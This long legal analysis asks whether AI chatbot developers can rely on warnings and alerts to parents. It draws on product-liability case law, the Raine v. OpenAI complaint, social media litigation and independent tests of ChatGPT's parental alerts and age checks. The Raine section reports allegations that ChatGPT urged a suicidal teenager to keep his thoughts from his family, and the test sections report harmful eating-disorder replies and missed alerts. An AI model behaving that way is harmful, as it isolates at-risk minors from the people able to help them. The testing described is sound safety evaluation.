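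That is a very large fall, but the count has no comparison group, and medical treatment and household habits also changed over those decades. Viscusi and Dalafave call the rules on safety caps counterproductive. They cite Viscusi's research from the 1980s, which suggested that some parents took less care because they believed the caps were childproof, and that others left bottles open because the caps were a nuisance. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Caregivers to blame for half of kids poisoned by prescription medications* (2020) describes a newer study of calls to five American poison centres. In more than half of the cases where a young child swallowed prescription pills, an adult had already taken the pills out of the protective packaging.

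These findings show how a design can lose much of its value when it inconveniences the adults who have to use it. They do not prove that the packaging failed, because the children whom a cap stopped do not appear in a study of poisonings.

### What a safer chatbot might do

Families suing over chatbots have complained of missing safeguards, and companies have since added some. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, reports that both *Garcia* and a suit by Adam Raine's parents against OpenAI allege a defective design and object to the lack of usage limits. The paper also describes changes companies have made and lawmakers have proposed.

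| Alternative design | Who has adopted or proposed it | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services | California requires this under a law of October 2025 | The system may miss a slow decline in which the user never mentions suicide |
| Interrupt or end conversations about self-harm | Character.AI has added ways to intervene | The user may feel rejected, or move to another chatbot |
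| Suggest breaks | California requires this for minors every three hours | The user can ignore the suggestion |
| Give minors a separate, more restrictive model | Character.AI | The company has to know who is a minor |
| Close open-ended chat to minors | Character.AI, from November 2025 | Teenagers lose the benefits too |
| Check users' ages | The GUARD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would require this | Mistakes, and a loss of privacy for everyone |

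Several of these depend on knowing the user's age. A company can ask for proof or use age prediction, in which software estimates from a person's behaviour whether they are likely to be a minor. Prediction takes less effort from users but makes errors in both directions. A teenager mistaken for an adult gets no protection, and an adult mistaken for a teenager loses features until they can prove their age. A developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so even a well-designed system involves choosing whether to leave more teenagers unprotected or restrict more adults.

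These changes show that companies can build such safeguards, but not that the safeguards prevent harm. Public Knowledge gives no figures on what happened to teenagers afterwards. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax most of the restrictions it had added to ChatGPT. His assurance, from a company facing lawsuits, is not a measurement of the safeguards' effects.

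Character.AI closed open-ended chat to users under 18 but not to adults, which could allow a better test. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after the change, much as Smith and colleagues compared younger and older children. They would also need to follow the teenagers to other services and account for those who had lied about their age. Without such a study, a plaintiff would have to rely on experts and the company's own records to argue that a particular safeguard would have made a difference.

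### The objection that no single design is safe

The comparison with lighters has a serious weakness, because a teenager may lose something when a chatbot stops answering, while a four-year-old loses nothing when a lighter won't light. The lonely fifteen-year-old in the invented case also used the chatbot for homework, and some of the evening conversations may have helped. A frank answer about suicide could be dangerous for one user but useful to a nurse, a novelist or a worried friend.

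Public Knowledge opposes broad age limits for this reason. It argues that the GUARD Act would shut minors out of nearly all chatbots and leave companies free to neglect safety for everyone else. It prefers a more restrictive version for minors, with the full model still available to adults. This partly answers the objection, because software, unlike a tyre, can behave differently for different people. Section 2(b) also doesn't require a plaintiff to describe one design that is safe for everybody, only a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk.

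However, the alternative design must not create equal or greater dangers. The CPSC worried that some smokers would switch from awkward lighters to matches. A teenager whose chatbot ends the conversation could turn to a less careful chatbot or be left alone at a bad moment. A developer with evidence that this happens often would have a strong defence. Without that evidence, the risk is only a possibility, and the chatbot could reduce it by offering a way to reach human help before ending the conversation.

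Developers may also argue that a complaint about design is a complaint about words. Section 230, a federal law, protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. Courts have dismissed many claims against social media companies because the alleged design faults concerned other people's posts. Public Knowledge thinks the law does not protect text that a company's own model generates, but acknowledges that others disagree.

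### Who has to describe the alternative

In many states, the plaintiff must identify a safer design. The Texas Legislature requires anyone alleging a design defect to prove that a safer alternative existed and that the defect caused the harm. Hecht, by then chief justice, wrote for the Texas Supreme Court that a manufacturer is not liable unless the risks of its design also outweigh its usefulness, and that a judge may decide that question if reasonable people could not disagree about the answer.

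A company's later improvements can help the plaintiff. In *Martinez*, the Texas Supreme Court allowed the jury to hear that Goodrich had adopted the stronger bead for other tyres a year after making the tyre that exploded, because the Texas evidence rule of the time permitted this in strict liability cases. Under a similar rule, a family could point to Character.AI's separate model for minors as evidence that such a design was feasible, but would still have to show that it was feasible when their child used the product.

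The AI LEAD Act, another Senate bill, would reverse the burden of proof. According to Public Knowledge, a developer whose system had caused harm would have to prove that it had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. This would help families, who can't inspect the model themselves. Public Knowledge objects that it would also expose small teams to liability when they release open models and can't control how others use them.

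James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted the 1998 Restatement on products, want plaintiffs to meet a matching requirement in warning cases. According to the review on Jotwell, *Fixing Failure to Warn* would require a plaintiff to set out a "reasonable alternative warning", stating what the supplier should have said, how, and to whom. Henderson and Twerski argue that warnings and safety features are both precautions, so when a supplier omits either, courts should examine its costs and benefits in the same way. They add that a defendant cannot fairly rebut the heeding presumption without knowing what the warning would have said.

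A critic responding to the review accused Henderson of having long campaigned to make injured people prove that they would have obeyed a warning. The critic also saw no evidence for Henderson's belief that workers would ignore a clear notice about cancer. The critic's worry about causation is fair, but a plaintiff could describe the missing warning without having to prove that they would have followed it.

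The proposal is not law. If courts adopted it, the words "to whom" would require the family in the invented case to choose a better email to the mother, a message to the teenager, or both. Their most convincing alternative would probably be a warning to the teenager in the third week. To send it, the developer would have needed a system that recognised the change in the teenager's mood and interrupted the conversation, so the family could also plead the missing warning as a design defect.

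## Whether the law treats parents as intermediaries

A developer that had emailed the mother in the invented case would want a court to treat her as an intermediary whom the developer could reasonably trust to protect her teenager. Judges in cases about children's products have seldom asked whether a parent is such an intermediary. They usually ask whether the danger was obvious or the label clear enough, and discuss parents incidentally. Still, their decisions give some idea of how far a manufacturer can rely on a parent.

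### Mini-bikes, baby seats and toy blocks

In 1972, two eight-year-old boys rode a Honda mini-trail bike on a public road in Washington State. They went through three stop signs and hit a truck they hadn't seen because they were looking at friends who were chasing them. A label in front of the rider restricted the bike to off-road use, and the manual asked parents to go through it with their "sons or daughters" before the children rode. In *Baughn v. Honda Motor Co* (1986), the Supreme Court of Washington upheld the pretrial dismissal of the boys' claims.

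The parents' own warnings also helped Honda. Both fathers owned motorcycles and had told their children to stay off the road. Two weeks before the accident, Bradley's father had spanked him and taken his bike away for riding in the street. Honda had not explained what might happen on a road, but Andersen observed that the parents had warned the boys of that danger "repeatedly".

That comes close to treating parents as intermediaries, but the parents had not learned of the danger from Honda. Douglas's father had opened the manual only to find out how to adjust the bike. The parents also weren't reliable on the day, since Douglas's mother knew that the boys were riding in the street and didn't stop them. Andersen also held that a warning must make sense to the people expected to use the product, adults or children, and nobody argued that the boys couldn't read the label. A developer that had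 sent a guide only to parents would therefore be citing a case in which the manufacturer had also warned the children. Andersen relied on comment j, which the American Law Institute has since abandoned, to reject the strict liability claim.

Andersen drew on several cases about BB guns, including one in which a Vermont court thought that even a seven-year-old knew a BB gun could injure an eye. In a Pennsylvania case in which a 14-year-old had shot and killed a friend, a concurring opinion reasoned that a better warning would have changed nothing, because the boy and his parents already knew the risk. AI developers will be able to make this argument more easily as news of the lawsuits spreads. But a mother who has read that chatbots can harm teenagers still doesn't know what a chatbot is telling her own child.

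One claim about a baby seat failed because the parents had read none of its warnings. Erica Blythe put her eight-month-old daughter, Hannah, on a kitchen table in a moulded foam seat called a Bumbo. Hannah allegedly fell to the floor and fractured her skull. The manufacturer had revised its warning after a 2007 recall to stress that nobody should use the seat on a raised surface. According to Courthouse News' *Baby Seat Manufacturer Isn't to Blame for Injury*, Judge Gregg Costa found that no reasonable jury could think the warning insufficient. He let the claims about design and negligence go to trial, where the jury rejected them.

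The Blythes' case differs from that of the mother who read half of a safety guide, although a developer might compare the two. Hannah's mother was using the seat herself, so she was not really an intermediary. The warning described exactly what she should not do with the seat, and she could have followed it by putting the seat on the floor. To follow a safety guide, a parent has to influence what somebody else does, in conversations the parent cannot see.

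The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, demanded more of the manufacturer in *Metzgar v. Playskool, Inc.* (1994). In February 1990 Ronald Metzgar left his fifteen-month-old son, Matthew, in a playpen for five minutes, and Matthew choked to death on a wooden block. The box recommended the blocks for ages one and a half to five but did not mention choking. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because he considered the danger too obvious to need a warning. The Third Circuit disagreed. Judge Mansmann also rejected the age range as an answer to the parents' claims, because experts had testified that it described a child's stage of development and was not mainly safety information.

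Judge Becker, who sat on the same panel, added that a warning to use a toy only under adult supervision would be legally inadequate if nobody could reasonably expect an adult to watch a child with it constantly. That statement is probably the most useful one in these cases for a family suing a developer. Few parents could sit beside a fifteen-year-old through weeks of evening conversations, so a developer that advises parents to supervise a teenager's chatbot use may be asking for something it knows will not happen.

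Judge Scirica disagreed with the majority and would have rejected the negligent design claim. He worried that its reasoning would expose every marble maker to a similar suit. Mansmann herself accepted that safer design often cannot replace supervision.

### Selling to the child

In *Moning v. Alfono* (1977), a twelve-year-old boy lost the sight of an eye when a pellet from a playmate's slingshot ricocheted. The Supreme Court of Michigan held that a jury should decide whether marketing slingshots directly to children was reasonable. A slingshot's danger is about as obvious as a BB gun's, but this did not end the case, because the complaint was about selling slingshots to children too young to use them carefully.

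In *Bunch v. Hoffinger Industries* (2004), an eleven-year-old girl was paralysed after diving into a shallow above-ground pool. A California appeals court upheld a verdict against the maker of the pool's replacement liner. The court refused to hold that the danger was obvious to a child of eleven, though an adult would probably have seen it.

The obviousness of the danger explains why Honda won and why Playskool had to face a trial, but it does not explain the outcome for slingshots, where the intended buyer mattered more. A parent who buys a motorbike for a child has decided that the child is ready for it, as Andersen inferred about the two fathers, whereas a child who buys a slingshot with pocket money makes that decision alone. A parent's presence seems to count when the parent controls the product at the dangerous moment, as Erica Blythe did, but the Third Circuit did not hold Ronald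 Metzgar's five-minute absence against the family's claims.

On all of these points, a teenager using a chatbot is closer to the children in Michigan and California than to the boys on the Honda. The danger builds up gradually, the teenager usually opens the account, and the parent is somewhere else. The developer's best argument for distinguishing the Michigan and California cases is age, since a fifteen-year-old can understand a written warning much better than a child of eight or eleven. But that is a reason to warn the teenager, and it does little to help a developer that warned only the parent.

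### What the law expects of a parent

A parent lacks a doctor's training and usually cannot see a teenager's conversations. Parents and doctors also have different legal duties. A patient can sue a doctor who carelessly ignores a drug warning, and courts that allowed suppliers to rely on a ski shop or a factory stressed that those businesses had legal duties of their own. A supplier has less reason to expect a warning to reach the user if the recipient faces no consequences for ignoring it.

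Many states protect parents from claims of negligent supervision. *Products Liability, Products for Use by Adults, and Injured Children* (Madden, 1994) describes a South Dakota case in which a child of two and a half lost a hand in a grain auger. The manufacturer tried to recover its costs from the parents, but a federal judge dismissed the claim because the law gave them this protection. California abandoned parental immunity in 1971, and its courts now consider what a reasonable parent would have done.

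People also act for reasons other than legal duty. Most parents care more about their children than any employer cares about its staff, and they can take away a phone without anyone's permission. A parent who properly understood that a chatbot was deepening a child's despair would almost certainly do something about it, but the difficulty for developers is that the parent has to find out first.

The law also does not make parents the gatekeepers of chatbots in the way it makes doctors the gatekeepers of prescription drugs. It comes closest in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires online services to notify parents and obtain their consent before collecting certain information from children under 13. But the act concerns data, and agreeing to let a company store a child's messages does not inform a parent of any psychological risk. The act also does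 not cover the fifteen-year-old in the invented case.

### When the parent was careless

Manufacturers often argue that the parents were at fault. Honda brought both boys' parents into the lawsuit as defendants, and Bradley's father had already sued and settled with Douglas's mother.

A parent's carelessness does not ordinarily defeat the child's own claim, because the injury is the child's and the child had no say in how the parent behaved. The 1965 Restatement states this rule expressly. The parent's carelessness can still affect how much a company pays. In California, a defendant pays for pain, grief and other non-financial losses only in proportion to its share of the blame. If a jury put 20% of the blame on a mother who had ignored an alert, the developer would pay 20% less for those losses, and the teenager would have to seek that 20% from the mother or go without it.

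Parents who sue for their own losses are more likely to have their own fault counted against them. After a child's death, California law allows one claim for what the child suffered before dying and another, for wrongful death, for what the parents have lost. A parent's share of the blame can reduce what that parent recovers for wrongful death. A developer that cannot use a safety guide to defeat a family's case might therefore still use it to reduce the award, by arguing that the parents had the information and did too little with it.

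The child's own conduct also matters. Madden explains that courts generally judge a child's care against that of a reasonable child of the same age, intelligence and experience. They also expect manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse. In a Minnesota case that Madden discusses, a child tipped over a vaporizer and was scalded by near-boiling water. The manufacturer was liable because it should have foreseen this. Madden thinks courts too often treat children's limited judgement as an afterthought, particularly when they excuse manufacturers because a danger was obvious.

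### Social media companies and missing notices to parents

In a large group of lawsuits against social media companies, the plaintiffs themselves raised the issue of warnings to parents, claiming that the products were defective because parents had not been told enough.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the main early ruling in November 2023, in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction/Personal Injury Products Liability Litigation*. It covered hundreds of cases against the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The plaintiffs alleged that the platforms let children open accounts without a parent's consent, or let them avoid the consent requirement by entering a false age. Snapchat let parents see whom their child was talking to but, according to the complaint, not the content of the conversations.

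The companies argued that the whole case was barred by the constitutional right to free speech and by Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Gonzalez Rogers considered each alleged defect separately. She allowed the claims about weak parental controls and missing notifications to parents, because a company could fix those defects without changing what users posted. A notice might lead a parent to limit the child's access or talk to the child. She also decided that parental controls were enough like physical products for product liability law to apply, comparing them to child-resistant locks on medicine bottles and channel locks on televisions.

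Claims that the companies had failed to warn of the platforms' dangers survived too, partly because the companies had not argued that Section 230 barred those claims and had raised a free speech defense too late. Gonzalez Rogers was also taking the allegations as true at that stage. She held that the companies' duty had to take into account that the users were children, but rejected the plaintiffs' suggestion that this made the duty stricter.

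The ruling makes it risky for a developer to tell parents nothing, but it does not mean that telling them is enough. A developer could need to notify parents to make its product reasonably safe and still owe the child a warning or a better design.

In March 2026, in one of the related state cases, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable to a young woman known as K.G.M. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reported that the decision could influence thousands of similar suits. The companies argued that their services could not be blamed for complex mental health problems, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Good Morning America reported that the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility for the damages to Meta and 30% to YouTube, which left none for her parents.

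K.G.M. said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. At six, a written warning would have meant little to her, so only her parents could have acted on one. By eleven, she might have understood a simple warning herself. The jury found that the companies failed to warn, but that finding doesn't show whom the jurors thought the companies should have warned, or when. According to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*, Meta had lost another child safety case one day earlier in New Mexico, where jurors set the sum it owed at $375 million.

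### A limit that only a parent can lift

Meta's next trial, against a large group of states, began in Gonzalez Rogers's court in August 2026. Meta agreed to settle about a week later. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a payment of up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to the court's approval. Users under 18 would get two hours a day on Meta's platforms and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifted those limits. Meta would also have to improve its tools for parents and accept an independent auditor.

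In 2023, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 barred design claims over missing default time limits and night-time blocks, because these measures would make platforms publish less of what other people had posted. The states obtained by agreement what individual families could not have won through those claims. Chatbot developers may be more exposed to such claims if courts accept that Section 230 does not cover text a company's own model generates.

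The settlement also changes what parents have to do. An optional control leaves a child unprotected if the parent is busy or has never heard of the setting, whereas under Meta's terms the limit stays in place unless a parent lifts it. A parent who lifts it has made a definite choice, rather like a father who buys a mini-bike, and a company that explained the danger on the same screen would have a much better claim to have relied on that parent. A developer could build such a limit and warning into a chatbot more easily than it could make parents experts on how its model behaves.

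The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers largely supported the settlement but asked about ways around the new controls, and about teenagers whose parents were unwilling or unable to monitor their accounts. The second concern applies to any defence based on informing parents, because some parents will be ill, absent or themselves the reason the teenager is unhappy.

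Teenagers can also leave apps that restrict them. Meta wrote in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that "they simply move to another". The claim is plausible, though it served Meta's interests because the company was urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits.

Courts do not have to follow a settlement as precedent. Smalley (2026) reported in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections* that many suits by parents, users and school districts were continuing and that the settlement's effect on them was unclear.

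### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. The *First Amended Complaint* (2025), which his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed that October, alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it about his distress. By April 2025, he was allegedly exchanging more than 300 chats a day with it.

The Raines claim that OpenAI had a duty to warn both teenagers and their parents. They say a careful company would have disclosed the risk of psychological dependency, told users not to substitute the chatbot for human relationships, and given parents detailed guidance on monitoring its use. They allege that these warnings would have made Adam more sceptical and let his parents supervise or stop his use. They also say OpenAI should have disclosed that its safeguards became less reliable in long conversations.

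OpenAI could try to use part of this against the Raines. To show that a warning to parents would have made a difference, the Raines have to say that they would have acted on it, and a developer would say much the same to justify relying on parents. But the Raines can say this without conceding OpenAI's defense. They claim that they would have been reliable if OpenAI had told them the truth, and a supplier that never gave the intermediary the information cannot defend itself by saying that the intermediary would have used it well.

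The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet nothing ended the conversations or notified his parents. It further alleges that ChatGPT urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family. If that is true, the product worked against the people OpenAI might name as intermediaries. The cases about toys and mini-bikes, including the Honda case, involved no similar allegation.

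OpenAI introduced parental controls after the Raines sued, so Adam's parents never had them. The *First Amended Complaint* calls the controls superficial because parents have to find, understand and activate them, and a teenager can still open an account without a parent's consent. It also alleges that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide. That allegation is hard to reconcile with the alerts for acute distress that OpenAI described to parents in December 2025, though how well those alerts work is a separate question.

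OpenAI denied responsibility in an answer filed in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and it blamed his misuse of the product. It also pointed to its terms of use, which require anyone under 18 to have permission from a parent or guardian.

That last argument has several problems. The sophisticated intermediary rule requires actual reliance, and it is hard to see how OpenAI relied on a parent's decision if it never checked that a parent had made one. A parent who gives permission also has not necessarily been warned. Anita Reyes's mother signed a form before her daughter's polio vaccination, but the form did not mention the danger, and Wyeth was still liable. And a teenager ignoring a consent term is a clear example of foreseeable misuse. The term might help OpenAI more on the question of fault, since a jury could think that a 16-year-old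 should have asked his parents. But the jury would also have to consider the allegation that the chatbot encouraged him to confide in it instead.

The Raines want the court to order age verification, parental consent for all minors and reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. They also want ChatGPT to end dangerous conversations automatically and to have refusals that users cannot get around. They therefore treat parents as one safeguard among several. By the start of December 2026, no jury in the coordinated California cases had considered OpenAI's consent term.

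### What companies tell parents

A parent can act only on what the company has disclosed. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 mainly accuse it of making unfounded safety claims, including to parents.

The states made a similar accusation against Meta. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement* (2026) says that Meta knew what its platforms were doing to children's mental health "while telling parents and the public something different". Because the case settled, no jury decided whether this was true, but the settlement would prohibit Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features.

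Such suits usually rest on consumer protection laws, so the states don't have to prove that a particular parent would have closed a particular account. A family suing for negligence would still have to prove that, but a finding that OpenAI had misled parents would badly weaken any argument that it had reasonably relied on them. In the Texas silicosis case, the foreman who reassured Raymond Gomez about his paper mask was relying on a label that understated the danger. If a developer tells a mother that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, she may reassure her child in the same way, and the child may trust her more than the company.

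Developers could respond by telling parents less about safety, but that would help neither group. Telling parents specifically what the safeguards fail to catch would protect developers better. Google's admission to parents that Gemini's filters are "not perfect" is honest but gives them little to act on. If the Raines are right about long conversations, a useful notice would have said that the safeguards become less reliable as a teenager's conversation gets longer.

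### Statutes and compliance

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, directs its warnings mainly at users. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The law does not require operators to notify parents. It allows injured people to sue and states that its duties add to those under other laws. A developer could therefore hardly argue that sending the reminders discharged its duty to warn under tort law.

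Some proposals would give parents a much larger role. The CHAT Act, a U.S. Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would require companies to get a parent's consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot and to tell the parent about any conversation involving suicidal thoughts. If Congress passed it, parents of teenagers would have some of the control over access that doctors have over drugs, but the bill would not give them the understanding that doctors have.

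The parental consent requirement in existing privacy law can fail in practice because it does little for a child who can enter a false date of birth. According to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win*, the judge ruled before the states' trial that Meta had not obtained parental consent as COPPA requires. Smalley reported that the states had alleged Meta relied on users' self-reported ages.

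Following a safety rule does not usually defeat a tort claim. Playskool's block barely met the federal rules on small toys and an industry standard, but Mansmann thought a slight change could almost eliminate the choking risk, and she sent the design claim back to the trial court. Compliance is ordinarily evidence that a company was careful, as it was for the maker of Carole MacDonald's contraceptive pill. Some states give it more weight. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if it followed a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk, although the plaintiff can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate. A legislature could make notice to parents a complete defence, but the statute would have to say so.

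### The ruling that would settle it

A settlement by OpenAI would not change the law, and even a large verdict against the company might not establish whether the law treats parents as intermediaries. Jurors might find a design defect without considering warnings, or find a failure to warn without saying who should have received the warning.

The clearest answer would come from a case in which a developer gave a parent a specific and accurate warning, the parent did not act, and the developer claimed that the warning discharged its duty to the teenager. In California, a court would have to decide whether the sophisticated intermediary rule extends to parents. *Webb* describes the intermediary as a purchaser in the supply chain. A parent has purchased nothing if the teenager opened the account alone, and Adam Raine paid for his own subscription.

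If the rule did extend to parents, the judge would have to tell the jury what counts as actual and reasonable reliance on a parent. The jury would need to decide separately whether the developer had adequately warned the parent, whether it had reason to expect that parent to act, and whether it should have warned the teenager as well. An appeals court could then review those instructions and bind the trial courts below it. Even that decision might not cover every family, because a developer would have a stronger case for relying on a parent who had approved an eight-year-old's account than on one who had received an email about a fifteen-year-old's.

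## Whether parental controls inform parents in time

The mother in the invented case could not act because she did not know what the chatbot was writing in the third week. She could not have learned this from a guide sent months earlier, but she might have learned it from an alert. A developer whose alerts usually reach parents while they can still step in would have a much better claim to have reasonably relied on those parents. Nobody outside the companies can yet show that alerts usually arrive in time, and the few published tests suggest that they often don't.

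### Linking a parent to a teenager

OpenAI can alert a parent only after the parent and the teenager have linked their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either of them can send the invitation, but the other has to accept it, and a teenager can link to only one parent at a time. The parent can then set quiet hours or switch off features such as voice mode, and the teenager cannot change those settings. But the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI tells the parent about the unlinking but sends no alerts after that. The link also ends when OpenAI concludes that the user has turned 18, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may sometimes reach that conclusion too soon.

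Character.AI left even more to the teenager. Before the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, the teenager had to invite the parent by email and either could disconnect at any time, according to a copy of its help centre kept by k-ID, which handles support for the feature. THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) describes an earlier, stricter version in which a teenager needed the parent's confirmation to cut off their access.

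Google gives parents more control, at least over young children. A parent must switch Gemini on for a child under 13, and Google emails the parent when the child first activates it. According to the *FAQ* for Family Link, Google's parental control app, supervised teenagers need a parent's approval to end supervision before they turn 18. *Google Backtracks on Teen Parental Controls After Public Backlash* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that Google revised its policy in January after parents discovered that it had been emailing children approaching 13 to tell them they could soon remove supervision. Google's help pages have not been consistent, though. On another page, Google tells teenagers who added supervision to an existing account that they can stop it themselves, but that their Android devices will then be locked for 24 hours.

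Meta runs its parental controls through Instagram's supervision tools, and in October 2026 it extended them to its separate Meta AI app, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026).

### What a linked parent sees

None of the four companies shows parents the messages. OpenAI tells parents nothing about the conversations unless it sends an alert. Parents using Character.AI saw daily screen time totals and received a weekly digest, but could not set a limit. Parents using Family Link can see which apps a child uses and for how long.

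Meta goes furthest in informing parents. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a supervising parent can see up to ten topics that the teenager raised with Meta AI in the past seven days, and the teenager can see the same list. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) adds that a topic appears even if the chatbot declined to answer.

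A weekly list of topics might have helped the mother in the invented case more than an alert would, because her teenager's mood sank over several weeks, perhaps without a single message that software would treat as an emergency. But she would have had to check the list regularly and notice a change, and she could not have learned from a topic label that the chatbot's replies were making things worse.

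### From a message to an alert

According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, software first flags messages that suggest a serious risk of self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers then looks for signs of acute distress. If the reviewers find any, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification. The alert briefly describes the concern and links to support, but doesn't include a transcript. OpenAI also sends alerts about accounts closed over violence and, since August 2026, about disordered eating. Alerts are on by default once the parent's and child's accounts are linked.

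In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents about teenagers' conversations with its own chatbot. *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (Meta, 2026) describes a similar sequence, in which an AI system flags conversations and a person reviews every flag. If the teenager's meaning is unclear, Meta alerts the parent anyway. The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta promised to extend them to supervising parents everywhere by the end of the year.

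Neither company commits to delivering alerts within a set time. OpenAI cautions that its alerts "are not real-time monitoring", may miss some concerns, and may not start until a few hours after accounts are linked. At launch, OpenAI was still working out when to call emergency services if it could not reach a parent, according to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025).

In early November 2026, Google's Gemini did not alert parents when children discussed self-harm. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, found unreleased text in Google's Android app that would tell children a parent will hear about chats "related to hurting yourself", though companies sometimes drop features at this stage. Schenck also mentions a new lawsuit, which alleges that AI Mode in Google Search discussed suicide with a teenager without warning the parents.

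### Two tests of ChatGPT's alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026. When testers posing as teenagers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, no parent received an alert. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, alerts came only on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

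In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports from inside the institute that the testers received four alerts in all, and that some of the conversations that produced no alert lasted an hour. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives a lower count, presumably for part of the testing, and reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. Many of the prompts would not have justified an alert, so neither count is a detection rate.

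After the tests, OpenAI disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, which could explain why accounts that were only minutes old produced no alerts. Fowler replies that the testers also saw failures well after that period, but gives no number. The institute was not an obvious opponent of OpenAI at the outset, since it takes money from AI companies, including some whose products it rates, and a Common Sense Media director had called OpenAI's parental controls "a good starting point" in 2025.

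A second test avoided the problem of new accounts. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes how the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, set up four pairs of accounts in October 2026, one each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. Each pair had one account for a parent and one for a supposed 13-year-old. The researchers linked the two accounts and waited at least a day. They then asked 30 questions from each teenage account, ten about suicide and self-harm, ten about eating disorders and ten about drugs and alcohol.

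The British and Irish parents received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received no alerts, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. No parent received an alert about eating disorders, even though the researchers judged half of ChatGPT's first answers on that subject harmful. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings, and objected that researchers do not apply the method consistently across AI products.

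The fast alerts show that human review can be quick. They also count against the institute's theory that alerts depend on weeks of accumulated history, since the British and Irish accounts had little or none. The results may differ because OpenAI changed its system between the tests, or because reviewers judge similar conversations differently. Reviewers might also have suspected that a researcher wrote some of the questions and correctly decided that no child was in danger.

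Neither test closely resembles the invented case. The second group started a fresh conversation for every question, so it could not test whether OpenAI notices a gradual decline within one long conversation. If OpenAI's system does give weight to an account's history, as the institute suspects, it could be better at catching a teenager who gets worse over several weeks, like the one in the invented case, than one who discloses a crisis for the first time.

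A chatbot can also involve parents by urging the teenager to talk to them. Fowler reports that ChatGPT recommended a trusted adult more often after the August launch. But where clinicians thought a reply should mention a crisis service, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. If the chatbot refers fewer teenagers to professionals, whether they get help depends more on a parent finding out.

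### Teenagers whose parents are not linked

Even a perfect alert helps only families that have linked their accounts, and companies have disclosed very little about how many have. Meta said in 2026 that the number of American teenagers under supervision had more than doubled in a year, TechRound reported. Without a starting figure, that could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. Many families could use these controls. In a 2026 survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute, 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot, and 40% named ChatGPT.

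Companies are trying to make parental controls easier to use. Parents can now ask ChatGPT to change a linked teenager's settings, and on 1 December 2026 Google announced an assistant that does the same for Family Link, offering parents help "just by asking" (Brooks, 2026, *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*). These tools should help parents who already use the controls, but they will not reach parents who do not know that their child has an account. When Character.AI introduced its parental reports in 2025, Futurism found a Reddit user who wrote, "Good thing my parents don't know what Character.AI is."

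Teenagers can also avoid the controls by giving a false date of birth, which OpenAI relies on age prediction to catch. The institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned puberty and middle-school homework and eventually wrote that they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teenage version. Character.AI had a similar gap. After it announced that it would close open-ended chat to minors, the campaign group ParentsTogether warned that new adult accounts required no proof of age.

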